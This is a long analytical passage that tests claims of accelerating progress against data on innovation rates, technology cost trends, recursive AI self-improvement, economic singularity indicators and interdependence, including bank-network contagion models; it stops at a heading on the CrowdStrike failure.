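In 2005 Jonathan Huebner, a physicist at a US Navy research centre in California, used a much longer list than Kurzweil's and reached the opposite conclusion, that innovation was slowing. He took more than 7,000 events from a history of science and technology by Bryan Bunch and Alexander Hellemans, and divided the number in each decade by world population. The rate peaked in 1873 and then fell. By 2005 it was about seven important developments a year for every billion people, roughly the same as in 1600. US patents per head of population had peaked in 1915. Huebner fitted a curve with an upper limit and estimated that technology had already reached 85% of that limit.

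The finding depends on dividing the number of developments by population. The world had about 550 million people in 1600 and 6.5 billion in 2005, so the same yearly rate of seven developments per billion people means about four developments in 1600 and 45 in 2005, a nearly twelvefold increase in the total.

The right figure depends on the question. The total is the one needed to know how fast the world is changing, since everybody can use an invention regardless of who made it. The rate per head is a poor guide to how hard inventions are to find, because most of the people added to the world since 1873 had no chance to do research. The number of inventions per researcher would be a better guide.

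Smart replied in the same journal, *Technological Forecasting and Social Change*. He accepted that the innovations people notice might be levelling off, but argued that innovation increasingly takes place inside technological systems, where people who compile histories do not see it. The software in a modern car, for instance, adjusts the engine many times a second, and no history of technology lists each improvement to that software.

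Smart has a point, and compilers also have trouble judging which recent events will matter. But innovations that nobody can count are not evidence of acceleration. If they are as large as he suggests, they should at least show up in prices or productivity, so the argument still depends on measured series.

### Technologies chosen for their records

A better sample would include technologies regardless of how fast they improved. Béla Nagy and colleagues came closer to this in 2013, with cost and production figures for 62 technologies, from transistors to beer. They compared six formulas by using each to forecast the later part of every series from the earlier part alone.

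Wright's law, by which cost falls by a fixed percentage each time the total number of units ever made doubles, performed best. A general version of Moore's law, in which cost falls by a fixed percentage every year, did almost as well. The two are hard to tell apart because production tended to grow exponentially. The results support steady exponential progress in many technologies, at very different rates. This is a weaker claim than Kurzweil's double exponential, in which the rate of progress also rises.

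The sample wasn't random. Nagy and colleagues used technologies with published records, and people are more likely to keep records of products that succeed.

In 2016 Doyne Farmer and François Lafond used a similar collection to work out how wrong such forecasts tend to be. They started with 66 series and dropped 13 that showed no statistically significant improvement, so their results describe technologies that were already known to improve. In the simplest version of their model, cost follows a steady trend with a random shock each year. The typical error of a forecast, on a logarithmic scale, is then

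K·√(τ + τ²/m)

K is the typical size of the yearly shock, τ is the number of years ahead and m is the number of years of past data. The first term comes from future shocks, and the second from not knowing the trend exactly. If K is 10% and there are 20 years of data, the forecast is typically off by a factor of 1.5 after ten years and 3 after forty. In real data, a shock in one year partly carries over to the next, which makes the errors larger.

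With the same figures, the typical error after 22 years is a factor of two. Kurzweil's formula for computing hardware was off by a factor of about 100 over a similar period, which ordinary noise is unlikely to explain.

The broadest survey is by Anuraag Singh, Giorgio Triulzi and Christopher Magee, who in 2021 sorted 97% of US patents into 1,757 technologies and estimated how fast each one improves. Mechanical devices for removing hair and wrinkles improve the slowest, at 1.9% a year, and take about 37 years to double their performance. A type of network software improves the fastest, at 229% a year, and doubles its performance in well under a year. More than 80% of the technologies improve by less than 25% a year.

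These rates are estimated from patent citations, not measured directly. The method relies on an earlier finding that technologies improve faster when their patents are more central in the citation network. That finding came from about 30 technologies with known rates of improvement, which ranged from about 3% to 65% a year. The 229% estimate is therefore far outside the range in which anyone has checked the method. The broader finding that a few technologies improve very quickly and most improve slowly is much more reliable.

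The slow majority matters because most products use both the fast and the slow kinds. Suppose that half the cost of a product is computing, which gets 50% more productive each year, and half is building work, which improves by 2%. After 20 years the product costs about a third of what it did, and computing makes up less than a thousandth of the remaining cost. From then on the product gets cheaper by only 2% a year, however fast computers improve, and the price of computing alone would not show this slowdown.

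### A series that slowed down

Drug discovery is the best-known case of falling productivity. In 2012 Jack Scannell and colleagues counted the new drugs that US regulators approved for each billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation. The number had halved about every nine years since 1950, an 80-fold fall. They called this Eroom's law, reversing the spelling of "Moore" in Moore's law.

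Several steps in drug discovery had meanwhile become much more efficient. According to Scannell, a chemist in the 1990s could make perhaps 800 times as many candidate molecules a year as before, and DNA sequencing had become over a billion times faster since the 1970s. A writer who cited only those steps could present pharmaceutical research as an example of accelerating returns.

Scannell and colleagues suggested several reasons why the gains did not produce more drugs. A new medicine has to be better than all the existing ones, many of which are now cheap, and regulators have become more cautious. Companies may also have relied too much on screening huge numbers of molecules against single targets.

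This series counts a cure for hepatitis C as equal to a slightly improved version of an older pill. The decline seems to have stopped around 2010, and a 2020 paper by Michael Ringel, Scannell and others reported a modest recovery. Anyone who uses drug discovery to show that progress in general is slowing is also selecting a trend, and would have to explain why the series should end in 2010.

### Are papers and patents less disruptive?

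Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk offered evidence of a much wider slowdown in 2023. They studied 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents with a score called the CD index. To score a paper, they looked at later work that cites the paper or any of its references:

CD = (A − B) / (A + B + C)

A is the number of later works that cite the paper but none of its references, B is the number that cite both, and C is the number that cite only the references. A paper that makes its predecessors obsolete scores close to 1, and one that people cite along with its predecessors scores below zero. The average score for papers fell by more than 90% in every broad field between 1945 and 2010. The average for patents fell by 79% to 92% between 1980 and 2010.

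However, the number of highly disruptive papers and patents stayed roughly constant. Average disruptiveness fell because researchers produced far more papers and patents that were less disruptive. As with Huebner's inventions, the conclusion depends on whether one looks at the total or the average.

Vincent Holst and colleagues argued in 2024 that even the fall in the average came mostly from faulty records. If a database fails to record a paper's references, B and C are zero, and the paper scores exactly 1 as soon as anyone cites it. Such records were much more common for older papers. Holst and colleagues also found that the plotting software had left these scores of 1 out of the original graphs, which helps explain why nobody noticed them.

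The effect can be very large. Suppose that papers with proper records always average 0.02, that papers with missing references score 1, and that the share with missing references falls from 30% to 1%. The overall average then falls from 0.31 to 0.03, a drop of 90%, although science has not changed.

When Holst and colleagues removed the faulty records, most of the decline disappeared. Park, Leahey and Funk replied in 2025 that a significant decline remains after accounting for those records. The dispute isn't settled, but the original figures of over 90% are no longer reliable. Even a real decline would be weak evidence about how fast a field is advancing, since a field can build quickly on earlier work without displacing it.

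### When it is fair to pick the fast ones

The best defence of Kurzweil and Smart is that selecting trends is legitimate if researchers choose them in advance on the basis of a theory. A doctor who thinks a drug treats malaria tests it on people with malaria, not on a random sample of patients. Similarly, someone whose theory predicts that information technologies will improve fastest is entitled to study those. Kurzweil predicts this because engineers can keep reducing the physical space that each bit of information takes up.

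Other researchers have similar theories based on design instead of information. James McNerney and colleagues argued in 2011 that a technology improves more slowly when changing one part forces engineers to change many others. Researchers can check for these dependencies in an engineering diagram before they look at the cost.

The defence works only if the theory includes a criterion, other than speed itself, for which technologies should be fast. Kurzweil's theory only partly meets this condition, since he first applied his law to all technology and later narrowed it to information technologies. However, the fastest technologies in the 2021 patent survey are mostly software, which supports the narrower law with data that Kurzweil did not choose.

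Even a successful defence would establish acceleration only for the technologies the theory selects. To extend the conclusion to society as a whole, Kurzweil would need to show that those technologies determine how fast everything else changes.

A fair test of the general claim would need rules that researchers fix before they see the results:

- They would draw technologies at random from a complete list, such as all patent classes or all categories of spending, and would keep the ones that stalled or disappeared.
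- For each technology, they would choose a measure of what users want from it, such as passenger-kilometres per dollar or years of healthy life.
- They would state in advance what counts as acceleration. The obvious choice is a rise in the percentage rate of improvement between the first and second halves of the record.
- They would weight the results by spending, so that a small niche in software didn't count as much as housing.
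- They would publish the answer whatever it was.

No published study appears to have done all of this. Nagy and colleagues tested forecasts on hidden data, but they used whatever records were available. Singh and colleagues covered nearly all patented technology, but their rates are estimates and do not show whether progress is speeding up.

Total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital, comes closest to meeting the condition on weighting, because it covers most of the economy. Robert Gordon estimates that in the United States it grew by about 1.9% a year from 1920 to 1970 and by about 0.4% a year from 2004 to 2014. Growth therefore slowed rather than accelerated, although critics say that such figures miss free services and improvements in quality.

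Someone could run part of the test soon. The patent survey's estimated rates have been public since 2021, so a researcher could pick 50 of the 1,757 technologies at random, measure how much each has improved since then, and compare the results with the estimates.

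## Does intelligence speed up its own growth?

Fast-improving technologies would change society as a whole if they set the pace for everything else. Artificial intelligence is the best candidate, because machines that do research could improve other technologies and also themselves. But people use "growing intelligence" for at least four different things:

- computation, the number of operations that machines carry out
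- performance, how well machines do on tests
- useful work, the tasks that machines complete for people
- the rate of discovery, how quickly people and machines find new knowledge and better methods

Growth in computing hardware need not bring equal growth in intelligence. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, notes that the number of transistors in the best circuits grew 33 million-fold between 1972 and 2022, yet few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. He also cites Neil Thompson and colleagues, who found that exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in weather prediction and in chess and Go ratings. The chess gains are larger than "linear" suggests, because the rating scale is logarithmic. A player with a 400-point lead should score about ten points for every one the opponent scores, so a steady rise in rating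 means exponential growth in the odds of winning.

Good test scores do not guarantee useful work either. In early 2025 METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, had 16 experienced programmers work on their own open-source projects, using AI tools for some tasks and not for others. The models behind the tools did well on coding tests, but the programmers took 19% longer when they used the tools, even though they believed the tools had made them faster. The tools have improved a great deal since, but the programmers' mistake is a reason to be careful with later figures based on people's own estimates.

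Useful work can also grow much faster than discovery. Suppose writing code takes 30% of the time in a research project, and choosing questions, running experiments and interpreting results take the rest. If a machine writes all the code instantly, the project still takes 70% as long as before, so discovery speeds up by a factor of only 1.4.

Smart cites an estimate that the cost of AI "thinking", meaning the price of a given level of performance, fell 40-fold to 100-fold a year over five years. For intelligence to speed up its own growth, the gains have to extend to the discovery of better AI.

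### The feedback condition

Researchers usually express the condition using r, the number of times software quality doubles each time the total research put into it doubles. Software quality here means the amount of research that AI can do on a fixed set of chips.

If machines take over this research completely, research input grows in proportion to software quality. Each doubling of quality needs 2^(1/r) times as much research as the last, but the machines now do twice as much research a month, so each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. In the general growth equation, p equals 2 − 1/r, so growth is hyperbolic if r is above 1.

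Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) illustrates this with an AI researcher that writes one paper a month. After two papers, the software is efficient enough for the same chips to run two such researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that takes 18, the doublings last 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress keeps slowing. If each doubling instead takes only 1.5 times as many papers as the last, the second lasts 1.5 months, and the formula reaches infinity after eight months. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but only in the first do they get harder to find faster than the research workforce grows.

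The table assumes that the first doubling takes 30 days. Ten doublings are roughly a thousandfold improvement.

| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Fifth doubling | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.32 | 4.36 | 30 years | about 60,000 years |
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 98 days | 4.4 years |
| 1 | 1 | 30 days | 300 days |
| 1.4 | 0.82 | 14 days | 144 days |
| 3 | 0.63 | 5 days | 80 days |

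Even a loop that gradually slows could bring dramatic gains at first. With r at 0.7, software would improve about 30-fold in the first 300 days. This assumes that the first doubling takes 30 days, which is a guess. Forethought estimates that when it published the report, software efficiency was doubling about every six months, and thinks that a huge automated workforce might cut this to a month or two.

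### Estimates of r

Nobody has observed fully automated research, so economists estimate r from human research. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) did this for five kinds of software in *Estimating Idea Production*. Their best data come from Stockfish, an open-source chess program whose developers test every proposed change and record how much it improves the program's rating. The researchers converted each rating gain into the extra computing time that would have had the same effect, and used the number of tests as a measure of research input.

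The table gives central estimates and 90% intervals. The interval for chess follows from the standard error of 0.15 in Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*

| Field | r | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.58–1.07 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 | 0.25–3.10 |
| Computer vision | 1.4 | 0.82–2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.6 | 0.46–3.67 |
| Logic solvers | 3.5 | 1.28–6.90 |

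Linear programming finds the best plan under a set of constraints, and logic solvers determine whether a set of conditions can all be true at once. Only the interval for logic solvers lies entirely above 1. For every field except chess, the researchers had only one average rate of progress and a count of the people publishing papers, which is effectively a single data point. Some of the data also measure the wrong thing. For example, the computer vision figure measures the cost of training a system, but the simple model is based on the cost of running one.

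Research seems to yield higher returns in software than in most other areas. For the American economy as a whole, Epoch AI quotes an estimate of 0.32 for the returns to research, and got 0.25 when it repeated the calculation.

Language models matter most, and the evidence on them is mixed. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) got a central estimate of r above 1 when they used published papers to measure research input. They also made an estimate using OpenAI's inputs from 2022 to 2025, when spending on computing power grew at a continuous annual rate of 1.3, staff at 0.85 and software efficiency at 1.1. If computing power counts for two-thirds of research input and staff for one-third, total input grew at about 1.15. Dividing efficiency growth by input growth then gives an r of about 0.96.

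This calculation also shows a problem with the simple model, which is that automation would multiply the researchers but not the chips they run experiments on. Labour makes up a third of research input. If only that third grows, the effective r is a third of 0.96, or 0.32. Ho and Whitfill find that the same adjustment brings all their estimates below 1.

### Chips, experiments and human review

The size of that adjustment depends on how well extra thinking can replace extra experiments. A standard way to combine the two is

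research input = (½·K^ρ + ½·L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

K is computing power for experiments, L is research labour, and a negative ρ means that neither can fully replace the other. If K stays at 1 and L grows without limit, research input can't exceed (½)^(1/ρ). This limit is 32 when ρ is −0.2, close to the 30-fold limit in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* It is 2 when ρ is −1 and about 1,000 when ρ is −0.1. A 30-fold increase would still cut a six-month doubling time to six days, while a twofold increase would only cut it to three months.

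Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate from AI companies' spending how easily researchers can replace computing power. They can do so easily in one model, but hardly at all in another, which assumes that useful experiments have to be nearly as large as the biggest current systems. The data do not show which model is right.

Forethought replies that better software also lets the same chips run more experiments. This works if small experiments are informative. But Hans Gundlach and colleagues found in 2025 that many past improvements in training methods helped mainly at large scale. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, give an extreme version of this dependence on scale, in which capability equals min(A, T)·T, where A is the quality of the methods and T is the computing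 power for training. Once A is larger than T, better methods add nothing until T increases.

AI may also speed up some parts of its own development and not others. Cunningham and colleagues consider two necessary processes that each use one unit of computing. If machines cut the computing needed for one of them by a factor of a thousand, the total falls from 2 units to about 1. Efficiency doubles, but further improvement to that process would save almost nothing. They expect such "growth spurts" to be common.

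Human review has the same effect. If people spend a tenth of each project checking the machines' work, and nobody can safely shorten the checks, automation can make the project at most ten times faster. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) also accounts for the delay before an improvement speeds up research, and for the possibility that only part of the gain may survive the development process. If training a new system takes three months, software can't go through a full retraining cycle every five days, whatever r is. Better methods may also shorten training, but developers usually use such gains to train larger systems.

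### Ideas that are harder to find

Nicholas Bloom and colleagues measured how research productivity, the rate of progress per unit of research effort, had changed in different fields in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). For Moore's law, it fell 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, so transistor counts kept doubling every two years only because the industry put 18 times as much research into them. Across the American economy, research productivity halved about every 13 years.

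This is evidence against automatic acceleration, because the chip industry had the feedback that Kurzweil's first premise describes. Engineers in 2014 designed chips on vastly better computers than those of 1971. If better computers had been enough to accelerate progress, a constant number of researchers would have improved chips faster and faster. Instead, a much larger number of researchers produced the same percentage improvement each year.

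But the same figures imply a high r. Over those 43 years, transistor counts doubled about 21 times while research effort doubled only about four times, so r was about 5. If research effort had grown as fast as the number of transistors, the simple model would have predicted an explosion. Computers helped with the research, but people still did most of it, and their numbers grew slowly. So Bloom's figures show that better tools alone do not guarantee acceleration, but not what would happen if the tools replaced the researchers.

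### Thorstad's case and a reply

Thorstad accepts for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence. He objects to the further claim that their intelligence will then grow at an accelerating rate until it is orders of magnitude greater than ours. He gives five reasons:

1. Sustained growth of this kind would be extraordinary, so the claim needs extraordinary evidence.
2. Good ideas become harder to find, whoever is looking for them.
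3. A single bottleneck is enough to slow the whole process.
4. Improvement runs into physical limits, including energy, materials and the size of atoms.
5. Intelligence grows more slowly than the computing power behind it.

Thorstad then argues that the best-known defences do not meet this burden. The philosopher David Chalmers proposed that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. As evidence, he pointed out that Alan Turing was only somewhat better at design than an average person, yet Turing designed a computer while the average person designed nothing of importance. Thorstad answers that this is one observation from the start of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was without being able to design a computer.

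A reply can accept everything in the second reason. The philosopher Nick Bostrom describes the growth of machine intelligence as design effort divided by the difficulty of further improvement. Thorstad makes a good case that the difficulty will rise, but growth slows only if difficulty rises faster than effort, and in a closed loop effort rises too. With r at 1.4, the eleventh doubling needs about 140 times as much research as the first, but by then the machines do 1,024 times as much research a month, so the doubling takes about a seventh of the time.

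The reply depends on r staying above 1, and Thorstad's other reasons are stronger on this point. Every estimate of r comes from a limited period of human research, so it is as local as the Turing example. A thousandfold improvement takes ten doublings, and r could fall below 1 at any of them as chips, data or human checks limit progress. Nobody has good evidence about how r would behave over that range. This supports Thorstad's view that defenders have not proved their case, but not a confident prediction that the loop would die out. He therefore goes too far in claiming that the falsity of the hypothesis "should be uncontroversial".

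### What the measurements of 2025 and 2026 show

METR measures AI systems by the length of the tasks they can complete. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, then finds the task length at which a system succeeds half the time, called its time horizon. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gave horizons of 3.5 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023), 60 minutes for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) and 214 minutes for GPT-5 (August 2025). The horizon had doubled about every 196 days since 2019, but every 89 days since 2024. In March 2026 METR corrected its method, which lowered the figures for recent systems by up to 20%.

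That is a real acceleration, at least on tasks of this kind, but METR can no longer track it with the same tasks. In May 2026 it estimated the horizon of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and it considers any figure above 16 hours unreliable. The measure therefore fails at the point where a self-improving loop would be most likely to show up.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines the results of many tests into one score, has no such obvious ceiling yet. Epoch AI finds that the best score rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before. Since September 2024 it has risen by about 14 points a year. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and its GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026, which is close to that trend. So the index sped up once and then grew steadily, whereas a self-sustaining loop would make it keep speeding up.

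The steady rise is still very fast. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a 15-point gain is equivalent to using about ten times as much computing power for training. But developers didn't need self-improving machines to achieve this. The computing power behind leading systems has grown four- or fivefold a year since 2010, and leading companies' staff has grown two- or threefold a year.

The companies' own figures concern automation more directly. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark published several of Anthropic's in *When AI builds itself* (2026), and the system card, the report Anthropic issued with Mythos Preview, adds a staff survey. In September 2026, Anthropic also gave a figure for the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads" under human supervision. OpenAI reported on its use of computing power when it launched GPT-5.6 in July, and METR surveyed technical workers in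 a range of jobs.

| Source | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Lines of code added per engineer per day, 2024 to mid-2026 | up about 8-fold |
| Anthropic | Share of new code written by Claude, May 2026 | over 80% |
| Anthropic | Share of AI research and development led by Claude | under 1% in February 2026, 26% in August |
| Anthropic | How often Claude made better research decisions than people | 50% for 2025 models, 64% in April 2026 |
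| Anthropic | Staff's estimate of their own productivity gain | about 4-fold |
| METR | Technical workers' estimate of their own gain | 1.4-fold to 2-fold |
| OpenAI | Share of research computing used for AI coding, over six months | up 100-fold |

None of these figures measures the rate of discovery. Lines of code are a poor measure even of useful work, since a longer program may do no more than a shorter one. OpenAI's figure measures an input, which may have started from a very low level. Anthropic used its own models to judge how much work Claude led. The figures indicate the same direction of change, but they can't show how much faster AI is improving as a result.

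Anthropic has also looked for a sustained twofold acceleration in progress and has not found one. Its engineers could still have become much more productive. If labour makes up a third of research input, making labour four times as productive raises total input by a factor of only 4^(1/3), or about 1.6.

### Is the loop strong enough?

Cunningham and colleagues combine such figures in a test. They call an acceleration self-sustaining if AI would keep improving faster and faster even when staff numbers and computing power stopped growing. In their model, this happens if the product of three quantities is greater than 1:

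- the return to research, which is the same as r
- the rise in research productivity from one extra ECI point
- the rise in the ECI from better software, which is about 6.5 points whenever efficiency grows by a factor of e (2.718)

They take r to be 1, because software efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. One extra point must then raise research productivity by about 15%. For comparison, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7.

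Opus 4.8 also scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which dates from a time when it was still uncertain whether AI helped programmers. If Anthropic's researchers have since become four times as productive, each point added about 9% to their productivity, since 1.09^16 is about 4. This is well below the threshold, and Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate. If the gain applies only to labour, and labour is a third of research input, each point added about 3% overall.

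The result is sensitive to r. At 9% a point, the loop would sustain itself if r were about 1.8, a value within several of the intervals for other kinds of software. The 9% is an average over more than a year, and the rate may have risen recently. If productivity went from 1.5 times its old level to 4 times over the last six points, each of those points added 18%. Cunningham and colleagues think the loop is getting stronger, so they do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

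### Smart's announcement

In his 2026 essay, Smart wrote that "we have now crossed a threshold" and that recursive self-improvement had arrived. As evidence, he cited OpenAI's statement on 5 February that a version of GPT-5.3-Codex had helped debug its own training. Whether he is right depends on which of several thresholds he means.

If recursive self-improvement means that AI contributes to the development of AI, it certainly arrived years before February 2026. Programmers at AI companies were already using AI to complete their code, and developers were training language models on text that other models had written. This definition also fits almost any technology, including blacksmithing, since blacksmiths have long made their own hammers.

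If it means that AI can carry out the whole process without people, it has not arrived. By Anthropic's own count, Claude leads about a quarter of the company's research and development, under supervision. When OpenAI announced an "automated research intern" in September 2026, it said that people still set its research priorities. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic and one of the more confident forecasters, said in May 2026 that there was a 60% chance of an AI system able to build its own successor by the end of 2028, which implies that he did not think one existed yet.

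A third possible meaning is that the loop has become strong enough to sustain its own acceleration. The steady rise of the ECI and the 9% estimate both suggest it has not, although the evidence is too rough to be certain. Smart's larger claim, that humanity has entered a new era, requires at least this third meaning to be true. A machine that finds bugs in its own training could save its developers a lot of time without changing how fast later machines improve.

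### Output and productivity

If AI were already speeding up discovery across society, economic growth should eventually rise. World output is still growing by about 3% a year. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives, in which nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years, which is less than half a percentage point a year.

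Official output statistics miss much of the value people get from AI chatbots. Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues asked people how much money they would want to give up chatbots, and found that the chatbots were worth far more to users than the companies earned from them. The survey would have to be repeated over several years to show whether these benefits are accelerating.

AI could also accelerate without much effect on the economy, at least for a time. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow abilities that improve AI software from the broad ones that most employers need. Machines learn most easily where a computer can check the answer at once, as in programming and much of mathematics. They might improve their own code very quickly and still be poor at running a building site or calming an angry customer. AI would then be speeding up its own growth, but Smart's claim that society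 as a whole is becoming more intelligent would need other evidence.

The economist William Nordhaus designed a more systematic set of tests in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021). His argument turns on whether computers and software can replace other inputs, above all labour. If they can, the economy should shift towards whatever is improving fastest, and growth should speed up. If they can't, the slowly improving inputs will hold everything else back. He therefore looked for several signs that should appear well before a singularity, including:

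- faster productivity growth
- faster wage growth
- more capital for each unit of output
- a rising share of income for the owners of capital
- a rising share of computers and software in the capital stock

Most of his tests failed. The two that passed measured capital's share of income and information technology's share of the capital stock. Both shares were rising, but so slowly that, if the trends continued, a singularity would still be about a century away.

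Nobody appears to have repeated the full set of tests with data from 2026. Information technology has probably become a larger share of the capital stock since the original tests, because the world's stock of AI chips has been more than tripling each year. That alone is weak evidence, because investors can build data centres in the hope of growth that never comes, and the leading AI companies still pay for much of their research with investors' money. Faster productivity growth would be much stronger evidence, but the executives in the 2026 survey neither reported it nor expected much of it soon.

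## Does interdependence keep growing, and does it make societies better?

Smart expects societies to become more interdependent as well as more intelligent, and the Acceleration Studies Foundation nearly equates interdependence with ethics. This view combines three claims: that interdependence keeps rising, makes systems safer, and makes people treat one another better.

Interdependence is the degree to which the parts of a system need one another to function. We can measure it by how much each part would lose if the links between them broke. It differs from connection, which only means that the parts can reach each other. Two strangers with telephones are connected, but neither would notice if the other's line went dead. It also differs from cooperation, which means working towards a common aim, because people often do that without needing one another. Dependence can be one-sided, as when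 a prisoner relies on a guard for food.

### Two towns and a road

Suppose Hilltown and Rivertown have 100 workers each. In a week, a Hilltown worker can grow three sacks of grain or make one tool, and a Rivertown worker can grow one sack or make three tools. Each town wants as many tools as sacks. Without trade, each can have 75 sacks and 75 tools a week. If the road between them closed, both towns could still have the same amounts.

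The towns then specialise. Hilltown grows 300 sacks, Rivertown makes 300 tools, and they exchange half, so each has 150 of both. If the road closes a month later, the workers go back to their old jobs and each town drops back to 75 of both, which is half of what it had while trading but no less than it had before.

A generation later, nobody in Hilltown can forge a blade, and Rivertown has built houses on its fields. If the road closes now, Rivertown has no food, and Hilltown has grain only until its ploughs wear out. The towns still exchange 150 sacks for 150 tools a week, as they did at first, but the loss from closing the road has grown from half to nearly everything.

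If Rivertown then finds three other places that sell grain, it no longer needs Hilltown, but Hilltown still needs Rivertown. The economist Albert Hirschman published figures in 1945 that show a real case. In 1938 Germany bought 59% of Bulgaria's exports, but these made up only about 1.5% of Germany's imports, so Germany could do without the trade much more easily than Bulgaria could.

### Which measures are still rising?

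The table gives approximate figures from the World Bank, the KOF institute in Zurich and the International Telecommunication Union. Trade here means exports plus imports.

| Measure | Earlier | Around 2008 | Latest |
|---|---|---|---|
| World trade as a share of world output | 25% (1970) | 61% | 57% (2024) |
| Share of trade in supply chains that cross at least two borders | 40% (1970) | 52% | just under 50% (early 2020s) |
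| KOF Globalisation Index, world average out of 100 | 44 (1990) | 58 | 61 (2023) |
| Share of people who use the internet | 7% (2000) | 23% | 74% (2025) |

Trade's share of output briefly passed its 2008 level in 2022, when energy prices were high, and then fell back. The KOF index, which combines economic, social and political links, has risen only about three points since 2007, after gaining about 14 in the previous 17 years. The share of people using the internet has kept growing quickly, but it measures connection rather than interdependence, and it can't exceed 100%.

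So the claim of a steady increase does not fit the last two decades or the first half of the twentieth century. Trade's share of output fell steeply between 1913 and 1945 and did not recover until roughly the 1970s. A series that starts in 1945 leaves out that fall. The record is consistent with the weaker claim that interdependence has grown over several centuries, with long interruptions.

The length of supply chains is no better as evidence for Smart. In 2012 the economist Thibault Fally estimated that the average number of production stages for American goods and services had fallen over about fifty years, partly because people were spending more on services. Researchers at the Bank for International Settlements found that international chains got longer between 2021 and 2023. Firms elsewhere in Asia had come between Chinese suppliers and American customers, probably because of tariffs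 and political tension. Adding these firms does not mean that Americans need Chinese parts any more than before.

Smart could answer that dependence has deepened even though trade has levelled off, as it did in the two towns. Standard trade models support the possibility. Costas Arkolakis and colleagues showed in 2012 that, in many of these models, a country that lost all its foreign trade would lose this share of its real income:

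1 − λ^(1/ε)

λ is the share of its spending that goes on its own products, and ε measures how easily buyers switch between home and foreign products. For the United States in 2000, λ was about 0.93. If ε is 5, the loss is 1.4%. If ε is 0.5, the loss is 13.5%, although the country trades exactly as much. ε is also much lower in the first weeks after trade stops than it is ten years later, once people have built new factories.

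The Dutch company ASML makes all the machines that print the most advanced computer chips. These machines are a tiny part of world trade, but any other company would need years to start supplying them. Smart would have a stronger case if he could show that goods this hard to replace are becoming more common, but there is no long-running worldwide measure of how replaceable traded goods are.

### Small losses and large ones

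The Foundation says that the ability to grow stronger under stress "comes directly from the strength, diversity, and quality" of a system's supporting networks. Banking is a good test of this, because banks that lend to one another can share a loss or spread it. *Systemic Risk and Stability in Financial Networks* (Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Tahbaz-Salehi, 2015) found that the outcome depends on the size of the loss.

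In their model, each of n banks earns a from its investments and owes v to outside creditors, such as depositors, whom it must pay first. That leaves a − v to spare. The banks also owe one another money. If one bank suffers a loss and cannot repay the others in full, they have less money to pay their own debts, and some may fail too. The threshold is n(a − v), the spare money of all the banks together.

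Suppose ten banks each earn 11 and owe outsiders 10, so each has 1 to spare and the system has 10 in total. Each also owes the other banks 20 and has lent them 20. The table shows how many banks fail when one of them suffers a loss.

| Who owes money to whom | Loss of 7.5 | Loss of 10.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Every bank owes all nine others equally | 1 | 10 |
| Each bank owes only the next one, in a ring | 7 | 10 |
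| Two separate groups of five, fully linked inside | 5 | 5 |

With a loss of 7.5, the unlucky bank uses up its spare 1 and is 6.5 short. If nine creditors share the shortfall, each loses 0.72 and survives. In the ring, one creditor takes the whole 6.5, absorbs 1, fails and passes on 5.5, and banks keep failing until the loss is absorbed. With a loss of 10.5, the nine creditors lose 1.06 each, which is more than the 1 each has to spare, so all ten banks fail. The two separate groups now do best, because losses in one cannot spread to the other.

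In this example, outside creditors lose 5.5 if the banks are in separate groups and 0.5 if all ten are linked. Half the banks survive in the separated case because depositors bear more of the loss.

Spreading a given debt among more creditors can make banks safer, but Acemoglu and colleagues also proved that the system becomes more fragile if every bank owes the others proportionally more, whatever the pattern of debts. The model doesn't show which pattern is best in practice, because that depends on how often losses exceed the threshold and whether governments rescue banks.

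Failures can also spread between networks of different kinds. In *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks*, Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues (2009) modelled two networks, such as power stations and the computers that control them. To keep working, each station needs one computer, each computer needs one station, and both must stay connected to the main body of their own network. When some stations fail, their computers stop. This cuts off other computers, which shuts down more stations. In an example from a later paper, *Catastrophic Cascade of Failures in Interdependent Networks* (2010), a fault at a single power station blacks out more than half of the system.

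If the links in a single network are random and each member has k of them on average, the network falls apart once fewer than 1/k of its members are left. For two networks that depend on each other, the threshold is about 2.46/k. With an average of four links per member, a single network can lose up to 75% of its members at random, but the pair can lose only 39%. The pair also fails more suddenly, with 31% of the members still working together just above the threshold and almost none just below it.

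Well-connected hubs usually protect a single network against random failures. In the coupled model they help much less, because a hub stops working if its partner in the other network is poorly connected and gets cut off. Most real systems are less fragile than the model, because a control room may have batteries and a power station may have staff who can run it by hand.

### The CrowdStrike failure

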